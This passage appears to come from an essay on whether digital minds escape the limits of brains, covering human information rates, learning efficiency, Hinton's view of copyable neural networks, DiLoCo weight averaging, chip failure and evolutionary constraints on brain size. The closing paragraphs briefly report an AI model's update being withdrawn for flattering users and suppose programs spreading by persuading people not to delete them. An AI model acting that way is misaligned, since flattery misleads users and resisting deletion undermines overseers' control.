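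Zheng and Meister's paper already contains part of an answer. They divide the brain into an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, and an "inner brain", which uses the few bits needed to choose what to do. Balance belongs mostly to the outer brain, where they accept that information rates are high. They also used published recordings of a tethered fruit fly to estimate that its turning response to a moving scene carries about 0.6 bits a second. One neuron in a fly's visual system transmits about a hundred times as much information about the same kind of scene. They concede that their estimate covers only one dimension of flight and that the rate may be higher in free flight.

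A person has around 600 muscles. If the brain and spinal cord independently chose one of 32 settings for each muscle ten times a second, that would take about 30,000 bits a second. The true figure must be much lower, because muscles work in groups. Sauerbrei is therefore right that 10 bits a second can't describe everything the nervous system does. But even at 30,000 bits a second, the eye would take in more than 30,000 times as much information as the body uses to control its muscles, and this muscle control wouldn't help a person learn a subject like algebra.

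The bigger difficulty for the transhumanist argument is that throughput measures how many different things a person could have done, not how hard it was to find the right one. A chess player who picks one of 30 legal moves after three minutes' thought has produced about 5 bits, or less than 0.03 bits a second, whether the player is the world champion or a beginner. A mathematician who worked for a year on whether a conjecture was true and then answered "yes" would have produced one bit. A low figure therefore shows that people read, type and memorise slowly, but not that they think badly.

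### Learning from very little

People also get a lot out of the little they take in, and language is the best example. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an English speaker has to learn, from the sounds of the language to its grammar. Their best guess was about 12 million bits, roughly what an old floppy disk held, and most of it is the meanings of words. At Landauer's two bits a second, twelve hours a day, a child could store all of it in less than five months. Children take years, so storage speed can't be what limits them. They have to work out from what they hear which sounds, meanings and rules are worth storing.

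People learn language from far fewer words than a language model needs. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, caps its main track at 100 million words, roughly the most that a child will have heard by the age of thirteen. Its organisers wrote in 2023 that language models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much and still fell short of people on many tests. The gap has since grown. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times the BabyLM cap, and a person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 200,000 years to read it all.

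This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because Qwen3 learned 119 languages and dialects, several kinds of programming and a vast number of facts, far more than any thirteen-year-old knows. Developers also use more text than they need, because text is cheap and more of it improves the result. The better BabyLM entries learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words. So for the same skill, the gap between what models and people need is smaller than the 270,000-fold gap in what they consume, but nobody has measured it well.

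Children also learn from more than words. If we count the raw signals from the eyes, at 10^9 bits a second, a thirteen-year-old has received about 2 × 10^17 bits, over a hundred times as many as there are in Qwen3's text. At 10 bits a second, however, the child has used only 2 billion bits, while the text contains more than 100 trillion even after allowing for how predictable it is. The two counts differ by a factor of about ten million, and which one is right depends on how much people learn from what they see without attending to it. But children born blind miss nearly all of the raw visual signals and still learn to talk, so visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

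Children also cannot have inherited the knowledge in their genes. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome, with two bits for each of its 3 billion bases, holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. This is far too little to hold the content of 27 trillion words, though it could be enough to specify a very good way of learning.

The same advantage appears outside language. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012, learned 1,000 categories from about a million photographs, or about a thousand for each. A child can often recognise a new animal after seeing one or two pictures of it. Today's language models have narrowed this gap in one respect, since they can often learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. But they can do so only because their developers first trained them on trillions of words.

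Brains take a long time to learn, but that doesn't mean they learn poorly. A machine can make up for inefficient learning by reading faster than any person can, and its makers need to train it only once if they can copy the result. This works where data is plentiful, but less well for a rare disease or a new experiment, where there may be only a few dozen cases to learn from.

### Neurons or organisation?

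If people take in little information because neurons are poor components, a better material would fix the problem. But a mind built from that material might still have the same limit if the cause is how the brain is organised.

Most of the evidence suggests that the limit comes from how the brain is organised. Noisy neurons are an unlikely cause, because a single optic-nerve fibre can time a signal to within a millisecond, and some single neurons deep in a monkey's brain can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. A shortage of neurons is also unlikely. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons that reproduces much of how monkeys make simple decisions. A fruit fly needs fewer than 200,000 neurons for everything it does, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has enough for 5,000 flies. The visual system uses the same kinds of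 cell to process thousands of patches of an image at once.

The brain can't think about many things at once. People doing two tasks at once delay the second until they have dealt with part of the first. Chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, although a player who could examine a hundred lines together would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, the discrepancy would be much smaller. He called their inability to do so "a deep mystery".

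A change of method can make people memorise much faster with the same neurons. Landauer's ordinary subjects kept about 2 bits a second, while the Speed Cards champion took in nearly 18 bits a second, at least for 13 seconds. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but memory champions aren't thought to have special neurons. They typically imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving each item somewhere along the route.

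This conclusion is provisional, because nobody has found the part of the brain that forces people to think about one thing at a time. The brain's organisation might itself result from its material. Long connections are slow and take up space, and a brain built from faster parts might have been able to coordinate several trains of thought. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that there seems to be a built-in speed limit that no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass. Zheng and Meister reach a similar conclusion about brain-computer interfaces, and predict that Elon Musk would communicate through one at about 10 bits a second.

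A whole-brain emulation would inherit the same limits. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would take in 10,000 bits a second by an outside clock, a real advantage that comes directly from the hardware. But it would still follow only one conversation at a party, keep only four or five things in mind, and need as many subjective hours of study as a person to learn Greek. To do better it would have to be reorganised, and it is an open question whether a mind is easier to reorganise in software than in living tissue.

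## What does a mind gain if it can be copied and repaired?

A person who has spent ten years learning Greek can't transfer that knowledge to a friend, who has to start from the alphabet, and the knowledge is lost when the person dies. A program that has learned Greek is a file, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run a copy that knows Greek too. This difference is probably the best reason to accept the claim in step 3 that another substrate has looser limits.

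### Hinton's two kinds of computing

Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, traces the difference to the hardware. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Engineers designed digital computers to do exactly what a person tells them. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets the same program run on any suitable machine. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its *weights*, the parameters that set how strongly each unit influences the next, and a copy of the weights works the same way on a new machine. Hinton calls such networks immortal. According to the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, they can survive the total destruction of their hardware if somebody has kept the weights.

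He calls the alternative *mortal computation*. An analog chip can multiply two numbers by using one to set a voltage and the other to set how easily a component conducts. The resulting current is their product. This takes very little energy, but no two components are exactly alike. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a learning algorithm can work around these differences, but the resulting network then suits only the chip it learned on. When the chip fails, what the network learned is lost. Similarly, one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain, because no two brains have the same neurons with the same connections.

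Hinton acknowledges that analog computing needs far less energy than digital computing. A mortal machine can also pass on its knowledge if a younger machine learns to imitate its outputs, although he calls education "a slow and painful process". He prefers digital machines partly because of *backpropagation*, the standard procedure for working out how to change each weight to reduce a network's errors. He says it scales much better than any procedure found so far for analog hardware. A better analog procedure would weaken that argument, but it still wouldn't let anyone copy the trained network.

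### How copies pool what they learn

Copies of a network can divide up a body of data and then combine what each has learned. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) sets out one round of a method called DiLoCo:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy trains separately on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. The system subtracts the old weights from each copy's new ones to find what changed.
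4. It averages the changes across all the copies, weight by weight.
5. It uses the average to update the starting weights, and every copy begins the next round from the result.

A single weight might start at 0.50 in four copies of a network. After the copies train separately, its values are 0.54, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.55. The changes of +0.04, −0.02, +0.01 and +0.05 average +0.02, so with plain averaging all four copies start the next round at 0.52. Every other weight in the network is averaged in the same way.

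Besides averaging, DiLoCo carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up. This greatly improves the result, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research.

Averaging dilutes what only one copy has learned. If the first copy's weight had risen by 0.04 and the others' hadn't changed, the average change would be 0.01. With 10,000 copies, it would be 0.000004. A critical article from South Korea, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), quotes Hinton comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. But by the arithmetic above, a lesson from one copy's data changes the others only slightly. It probably has to appear many times, or in many copies' data,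 before they all learn it.

Copies also drift further apart the longer they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the resulting tradeoff, in which merging less often reduces communication but produces a worse average.

### A merge and a sentence

Hinton often compares a merge with speech. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. *Hinton*, a set of personal notes on one of his lectures, gives a figure of about 100 bits for a sentence. A 20-word sentence has about 100 characters, so this figure fits the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister use for English.

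One of the models that the Google team trained has 5 billion weights. Computers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, so a full set of changes comes to 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that DiLoCo sends one such set per round instead of one per training step. One set holds as much information as 800 million sentences. A teacher who speaks 150 words a minute needs 8 seconds for a 20-word sentence, so saying them all would take about 200 years without a break. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would send the set in 8 seconds.

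But this comparison counts bits sent, and the copies learn far fewer bits than they send. The finished model takes up 80 billion bits, so it can't contain more knowledge than that. Each copy sends that many bits at every merge, so after a thousand merges it has sent a thousand times as much as the model can hold. Most of that must be noise, repetition or corrections to earlier changes. A listener already has most of the knowledge needed to use a sentence, so "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route with about 20 bits.

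In the Bristol abstract, Hinton says that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". The worked example gives an even bigger ratio for bits sent, but nobody has a good estimate of the ratio for knowledge. Copying a whole model gives the new copy every skill of the original as soon as the file arrives and a computer is running it, which no teacher has ever done for a pupil.

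### What copies share in 2026

Developers pool what many copies of a model learn whenever they train a large language model. In the ordinary method, the copies process different data at the same time and average their proposed changes after every step. With a method called DiLoCo, they can combine their changes much less often. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites work that cut communication between copies by a factor of up to 500, in models with up to 10 billion weights.

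The Google team trained its 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, once with the ordinary method and once with eight loosely linked groups of chips, each with its own copy. The loosely linked version averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for the ordinary one. With a smaller model, the team ran the copies on two types of chip, so some copies were much slower than others. Merging whichever copies were ready within a short grace period worked about as well as waiting for all eight. Without the grace period, the system usually merged only one copy at a time, and the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. So learning can move between different machines, as Hinton says, but how well this works depends heavily on how the copies are merged.

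Once a company releases a chatbot, most of this stops. According to OhmyNews, today's large models don't learn from conversations as they happen. Their weights stay fixed until the company trains a new version. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the system has added saved text from earlier conversations to the model's input. People can share information in much the same way by keeping a common notebook, though they read more slowly.

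The article also objects that the copies don't compute exactly the same thing, because rounding and timing vary between machines. This is true, but it doesn't weaken Hinton's case much, because the stored weights are identical and training tolerates such small errors.

Small models on phones are an exception to the rule that released copies don't learn from each other. In federated learning, from which DiLoCo descends, each phone trains a copy on its owner's data and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a server, which averages them. Google began testing this on its phone keyboard in 2017. Companies have reasons to be more careful with large chatbots. Their conversations contain private information, mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead, and a bad lesson would reach every copy.

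Updates can also destroy old knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, because training on new material changes weights that existing skills depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. When they taught it to add two, it could no longer add one. People forget too, but learning Greek doesn't usually erase their French.

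Developers can protect a model's old skills by mixing old training material with the new. Using equal amounts doubles the work. If they instead start again from nothing to add a billion tokens to a model trained on a trillion, 99.9% of the work repeats earlier training. This can still be worthwhile because every copy benefits from one training run. For now, though, the copies of a digital mind improve together only when they get a new version. Between versions, their weights don't change as they work, while a human apprentice gets a little better every week.

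### Editing, copying and swapping memories

In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says it would be easy to add neurons to one area of an emulated brain, or make them more excitable, and see what happened. The same experiment on a living brain would be far harder. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification, then testing them over a long period and deleting those that had not improved.

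This method works even if nobody understands the mind. This matters because an engineer can read and change any of a network's 5 billion weights without knowing what that weight does, and can't look up which ones to change to teach the network Greek. Trial and error avoids this problem only when a test can detect the harm. Sotala gives the example of an upload, or emulated person, who tries to remove the stress of friends dying by creating a delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards, the upload may not want to repair the damage.

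Exact copying needs less understanding than editing. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18, and notes that people often take two or three decades to become productive. A digital worker would cost only the hardware to run it. He also describes a proposal by Carl Shulman in which an employer saves an upload while it is rested and motivated, then restores that version whenever the upload tires. The upload would lose whatever it had learned since the save, unless somebody found a way to keep it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add that an owner who deleted a mind could immediately replace it with a fully developed one of the newest edition. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person.

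A thousand copies of a good engineer could do a thousand jobs, but they would be less useful as a committee because they would all start with the same blind spots. Sotala also doubts that copied uploads would necessarily cooperate better than people do.

Swapping memories is harder than copying whole minds. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. He adds that minds can do this only if they store knowledge in a common format. For example, the first unit in one neural network might respond to cats and the second to dogs, while a separately trained network has them the other way round. Both networks work, but averaging their weights would produce two units that each respond to a mixture of cats and dogs. DiLoCo avoids this problem because its copies start each round with the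 same weights, so each unit has roughly the same function in every copy.

Bostrom says that the first whole-brain emulations wouldn't be able to swap memories easily. Sotala and Valpola (2012) note that earlier writers mostly assumed the same even for two copies of one upload, which would share their past but have no special way to share anything new. They consider merging separate minds as a remedy, but this is hypothetical. If an emulated surgeon made a thousand copies of herself and one of them learned Greek, the other 999 would therefore still have to study it. People who hoped to become software couldn't count on Hinton's advantage, which belongs to minds that engineers have built for sharing.

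### How bodies wear out

In Minsky's account of ageing, the body replaces some of its damaged molecules, but damage accumulates when it does so too slowly. The proteins in the lens of the eye, for example, lose their elasticity, so people eventually need reading glasses. Natural selection does little to stop this, because it favours early reproduction and acts only weakly on adults who have already raised their young. It doesn't favour perfect repair of genes either, since a species whose genes never mutated couldn't adapt.

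He concluded that ageing is probably inevitable in every living thing, though he knew of some fish, tortoises and lobsters whose death rates don't seem to rise with age. He also wrote that there were no records of any animal living for 200 years, but such records now exist. Researchers counted the growth lines in the shell of a clam collected off Iceland in 2006 and put its age at 507. In 2016 a team used radiocarbon in a Greenland shark's eye lens to estimate its age at about 392 years, with a lower bound of 272.

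Minsky was also wrong that humans were the longest-lived warm-blooded animals. Chemical changes in the eye of one bowhead whale suggest it was about 211 years old, give or take 35. The whale is the most relevant of these animals because it has a large mammalian brain. If the estimate is right, such a brain can keep an animal alive for around two centuries, so the human maximum of about 115 years in Minsky's article isn't a limit on mammalian tissue in general. His broader claim that damage is eventually fatal may still be true, since no known whale has lived for a thousand years.

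### Neurons outlast chips

Bostrom writes that brains begin to decay permanently after a few decades, and that microprocessors don't have this limitation. A brain's performance does decline, but its neurons are durable. Most neurons in a person's cortex formed before birth, even at ninety. Counts in people who died at different ages suggest that the cortex loses only about a tenth of its neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. In 2013 Lorenzo Magrassi and colleagues reported transplanting developing neurons from mice into the brains of rats, which live longer. The neurons survived for up to three years, about twice the average lifespan of the mice they came from. At least in that case, neurons normally die with the animal before they wear out.

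Chips wear out because heat and current slowly damage their wiring and transistors. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That averages one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. This figure isn't a lifespan, because software and networks caused some of the interruptions and many chips were used again. Nobody can reliably say how long today's AI chips last, because they are only a few years old and owners often replace them when better ones come out. But few people expect any of them to be running in ninety years.

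The problem gets worse as the number of chips grows. If each chip suffers an interruption once every *T* years on average, a cluster of *N* chips suffers one every *T*/*N* years. The Google team simulated a deliberately harsh case with 1.2 million chips and a *T* of one year, which meant a failure about every 26 seconds. When every failure stopped the whole system, the cluster spent only 27% of its time on useful work. This rose to 58% when the system could continue with fewer chips, and to 88% with eight loosely linked copies. A brain loses neurons throughout adult life without having to stop and restart.

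Digital minds can outlast brains even though their parts may fail sooner, because someone can move the weights to new hardware. Calling them immortal is a little strong, since somebody has to keep copying the weights as disks fail, and an industry has to keep building machines that can run them. Living things have preserved their genes in a similar way for more than three billion years, copying them from cell to cell while the bodies that carried them died. But genes don't record what a brain has learned. As Bostrom points out, each new person is born helpless, remembering nothing of what their parents knew.

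## Why has evolution not made brains better?

Nervous systems have been evolving for about 600 million years, so if a bigger brain or a better memory is as useful as transhumanists think, natural selection has had plenty of time to produce one. One possible reason it hasn't is that better brains would have helped but neurons couldn't provide them. That would support step 3, since another material might do better. The other possible reason is that better brains would have brought little benefit or made their owners worse at something else. That would count against step 2, and a new material might not help.

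### The price of a bigger brain

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. In newborns the share is about 65%. If an adult burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses 320 of them. That is roughly the energy in a cheese sandwich, which matters much more to somebody who has to dig up or catch every meal than to an office worker.

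Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. If every neuron had to stay connected to the same fraction of the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections, and they would have to be longer. Large mammals instead have brains made of modules, with dense wiring inside each one and few long-distance links between them. Even so, as brain size increases across species, the volume of white matter, which consists of axons, grows faster than that of grey matter, which does most of the processing. A cow is no cleverer than a mouse, even though its brain is more than 100 times as large.

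Thicker axons would make up for the longer distances, but they use more energy and space. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, because speed rises with the square root of width. An axon would have to be four times as wide to double the speed, and it would then take up sixteen times the space. Fatty insulation speeds up signals more efficiently, but it takes up space too.

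Some evidence suggests that this wiring affects intelligence. In 2014 Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and colleagues found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. These results fit step 2, but the second study was small, and neither study can show whether good wiring makes people cleverer or whether something else, such as a healthy childhood, improves both.

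### Counting neurons

Primates have partly avoided this problem. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, found that in most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates most neurons stay small, and doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

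Neuron counts also help explain why the animals with the largest brains aren't the cleverest. About 97% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement. In a 2005 review, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke concluded that the best guide to a species' intelligence was the number of neurons in its cortex, together with how fast they work. This is better evidence for step 2 than Bostrom's comparison of brain sizes, although the species also differ in many other ways, including whether they have language.

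Brain size matters less among people. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) raises it to 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that brain size accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in ability.

Herculano-Houzel thinks that food limited the number of neurons. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, use about 9% of their calories on the brain, and forage for up to eight hours a day. That leaves little time to find food for a larger brain, unless the body is smaller. She argues that our ancestors solved this about 1.5 million years ago by cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food. On her estimates, *Homo habilis* had perhaps 40 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* 60 billion and modern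 humans 86 billion.

The timing is uncertain. Some of the best early evidence of fire inside a cave, from Wonderwerk in South Africa, is only about a million years old. Eating more meat, or cutting and pounding food before eating it, might have provided the extra calories earlier. In all these explanations, food limits brain size, but most people in rich countries could now easily feed a larger brain.

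### The birth canal

Another old explanation is that brain size was limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. On this view, intelligence favoured large heads but walking upright required narrow hips, so human babies are born early and helpless. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that the birth canal severely limited newborns' head size, and point out that caesarean sections have partly removed the limit.

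Other researchers have challenged this account. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that pregnancy ends when it does because the growing baby is close to needing more energy than its mother can supply. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues measured the energy people used while walking and running, and found that wider hips didn't increase it. If so, it is unclear why natural selection didn't widen the pelvis. Birth was dangerous for large-headed babies and their mothers, so the pelvis probably mattered to some extent. But a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and a longer childhood could have allowed more growth after birth. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this was too risky for our ancestors, because a child who matures slowly depends on other people for longer.

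### How thin can an axon be?

If brains can't easily grow, they might fit more into the same space by using thinner axons. Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin, then both at the University of Cambridge, found that random noise limits this. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A spike travels along an axon because *ion channels*, tiny protein gates in the cell's membrane, open and let in charged sodium atoms. The change in voltage opens the next channels along, and so on.
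2. Each channel is a single molecule, and heat can shake it open or shut. The voltage changes only the probability that it is open.
3. In a thick axon, the charge from one stray channel spreads out easily and does little.
4. In a thin axon, the charge meets more resistance, so one open channel changes the voltage more. By the standard theory of nerve fibres, halving the width makes this effect about 2.8 times larger.
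5. Below a certain width, one channel that stays open long enough can start a spike on its own. The neurons at the other end respond as if the spike were real.

*Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) puts the critical width at about 100 nanometres, which is also the width of the thinnest known fibres. In their simulations, thinner axons produced more than five false spikes a second, and doubling or halving the channel density made little difference. Stiffer channels would be less sensitive to heat, but Laughlin told Scientific American that neurons would have to use more energy to control them.

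Laughlin also told the magazine that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. This seems to confuse the width at which false spikes begin with the width at which communication fails. The figures come from a 2005 paper he wrote with Faisal and John White. The Harvard database BioNumbers, in its entry *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, gives the paper's critical widths as 150 nanometres for a mammal's axon and 200 for a squid's. A second entry shows that "critical" meant more than 0.02 false spikes a second, or one every 50 seconds. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports that noise makes axons useless only below 80 to 100 nanometres.

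The 2007 paper also shows that axons become less reliable well before they fail. In a simulated axon 200 nanometres wide, the timing of spikes varied by about 0.4 milliseconds where they started and 0.6 milliseconds after travelling 2 millimetres. Each spike carried about 3.5 bits at the start and 2.6 at the end, a loss of about a quarter. Spikes almost never disappeared, even in the thinnest axons. These results come from simulations because such fine axons are very hard to record from. The results held when the researchers changed the properties of the channels and membranes by 50%.

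Cell bodies also have a minimum size. Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, calculated that compartments less than 2 micrometres across would fire about 30 false spikes a second. They would also lack room for the mitochondria needed to power those spikes.

The thinnest axons have almost no room for improvement, but typical ones have some. The side branches that connect neighbouring neurons in the cortex average about 300 nanometres wide. Making them a third as wide would save eight ninths of their volume, but their signals would be slower and much noisier. Laughlin doubts that brains face any hard limit like the speed of light, and expects further investment to bring gradually smaller gains.

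### Does a better memory have a price?

Some drawbacks of a better brain may be mental. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, Hills and Hertwig (2011) ask why, if a better memory is always an advantage, small molecular changes that improve memory haven't spread. Their example is the NMDA receptor, a protein at the synapse that helps strengthen connections during learning. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group reported that mice bred to make more of one part of this receptor learned and remembered better than ordinary mice. Two years later, another group found that mice with the same change also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

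Hills and Hertwig also use evidence from drugs. A moderate dose of a stimulant often improves performance and a larger one worsens it, so a graph of performance against dose looks like an upside-down U. A dose that helps somebody with poor attention may hinder somebody with good attention. Hills and Hertwig conclude that the mind is a delicate balance, and that improving one ability tends to disturb others. For example, a reader who never gets distracted from a book may not notice the smell of smoke. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (2014) cites a review that found signs of similar trade-offs between long-term and working memory, and between keeping memories stable and updating them.

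The drug results are weak evidence about what minds could be like. They show that the brain works best with a certain amount of a chemical. An engine also runs best with a certain mixture of fuel and air, but people can still build a better engine.

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test also usually do well on others, a pattern that *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence* (2020) describes as one of the most replicated findings in the behavioural sciences. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports a similar pattern across species and takes it as evidence that there are few trade-offs between abilities. That conclusion is too strong, because abilities can go together even when there are trade-offs between them. Rich people often have both bigger houses and bigger cars, even though money spent on a house can't also buy a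 car. Similarly, some brains may be better at everything because they are healthier or better nourished. But the pattern does make it unlikely that highly intelligent people are generally worse at some other mental ability.

Breeding experiments provide more direct evidence that better brains have drawbacks. In 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies bred for better learning produced larvae that competed less well when food was scarce. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring, although the females did better on a learning test. In both cases the animals became cleverer but worse at surviving or reproducing, which matters a great deal in natural selection but might be acceptable to an engineer.

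### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

Bostrom and Sandberg advise anyone trying to improve a human ability to first ask why people haven't already evolved the improvement. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

One reason is that conditions have changed. Our ancestors couldn't count on spare calories or surgeons, so a mutation for a larger brain could easily have killed them or their mothers. Both dangers are less serious now. People also need different abilities now. A hunter-gatherer had to keep watching for predators, while an accountant has to ignore the surroundings for hours. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might now benefit from better abstract reasoning even if they lost some of their sense of smell or their ability to find their way by landmarks.

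Another answer is that people want things that natural selection doesn't favour. Contraception is the clearest case, since it prevents the reproduction that sex evolved for, yet many people are glad to have it. Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but most people would be happier with less of them. But anyone who proposes a change on these grounds should be able to say how it would have reduced survival or reproduction, because an unknown effect might be a serious illness.

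The last answer is that evolution couldn't produce the change. Bodies build themselves from proteins in warm water, so they can't make diamond teeth or silicon chips. Natural selection also doesn't favor changes that are harmful at first, even if they would eventually help. Bostrom and Sandberg think our ancestors would have been better off without an appendix, which can become fatally infected. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so a species can't get rid of it by shrinking it a little at a time. Useful genes also spread slowly. A gene that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from one copy in 10,000 to half the population.

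This third answer helps the transhumanists, because it means the fact that no animal has evolved an electronic brain is no evidence that such a brain would work badly. But Bostrom and Sandberg say it applies only if evolution could not have produced the same benefit another way. Exact copying of minds and million-fold speed meet this condition, because no arrangement of neurons could provide them. Better memory does not, because natural selection could have changed people's NMDA receptors, even though it couldn't have given them a memory chip. This still leaves the question of why people don't remember more. If the reason is that remembering too much makes people think less well, a chip could have the same effect.

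### Limits that any learner would face

The limits on axon width are specific to neurons. Chips avoid them because metal wires don't use ion channels, although random variation also becomes a problem in very small transistors. The shortage of calories and the danger of childbirth come from our evolutionary history. Wiring is only partly a biological problem. Neurons make it slow and bulky, but engineers who want to connect every chip to every other also need ten thousand times as many connections for a hundred times as many chips.

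Some difficulties come from learning itself. One is the choice between *exploring*, or trying something new, and *exploiting*, or using what already works. Suppose a visitor knows one restaurant that scores 7 out of 10, and a second, untried restaurant is equally likely to score 4 or 9. On the last night, the visitor should go back to the first restaurant, because the new one would score only 6.5 on average. With ten nights left, the visitor should try the new one. If it scores 9, ten dinners there total 90 points. If it scores 4, one dinner there and nine at the old restaurant total 67. The average is 78.5, compared with 70 for never trying it.

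A faster mind would work out the answer sooner, but it would still have to eat a dinner there to learn how good the food was. Copies of a mind would waste fewer dinners, since one copy can try the new restaurant and tell the others. But they still have to decide how many of them should explore, and each copy that does still risks a bad dinner.

Another difficulty is that remembering details can make it harder to generalise. A child learning what dogs are has to ignore the differences between one dog and the next. If the child treated every detail as important, they might not recognise a dog of an unfamiliar colour. Statisticians have the same problem when they draw a curve through noisy measurements. A curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, so it often predicts the next measurement badly.

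This tension is weaker for machines than one might infer from Hills and Hertwig's argument. Very large neural networks can memorise much of their training data and still generalise well. A digital mind can also keep an exact record in a separate file and consult it only when necessary, as people do with diaries. It would still have to decide which records were relevant, which gets harder as they accumulate. Neural networks also face a related conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones, which causes catastrophic forgetting. The existing remedies use a lot of resources and only partly solve the problem.

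### Errors, copies and competition

Minsky held that no animal could evolve perfect error correction, because it would stop mutation and leave the animal's descendants unable to adapt. He was right that a species needs mutation in the long run, since without it the species could only reshuffle the genes it already had. But this doesn't explain why bodies wear out. Mutations in a liver or a brain don't pass to the next generation, so an animal could in principle repair those organs perfectly and still have offspring with new mutations. A gene for better repair can also spread because it helps the animals that carry it now, whatever its effect on their descendants in ten thousand years. The energy needed for repair is probably a better explanation. Bostrom and Sandberg note that one well-studied system for repairing DNA uses so much energy that it can damage the cell it is protecting.

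Digital minds could avoid Minsky's dilemma. An engineer can keep a perfect copy of a program and change another, so preserving the mind and improving it don't conflict. Minsky called this kind of process "unnatural selection". It can follow a plan and, unlike genes, pass on what an individual has learned.

Digital minds might also evolve in ways that nobody planned. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that the differences affect how many copies get made. Software can meet all three conditions, and it can evolve quickly. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a gene with a 10% advantage takes 92 generations to spread from one in 10,000 to half the population, or about 2,300 years in humans. A program with the same advantage that was copied once a week would take less than two years.

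The programs that spread wouldn't have to be the most intelligent. They might be cheaper to run, more pleasant to talk to, or better at persuading people not to delete them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings might have contributed. Training produced that flattery without any competition between copies, but a market that rewarded the most popular model could also favour it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that pursue their own interests at people's expense.

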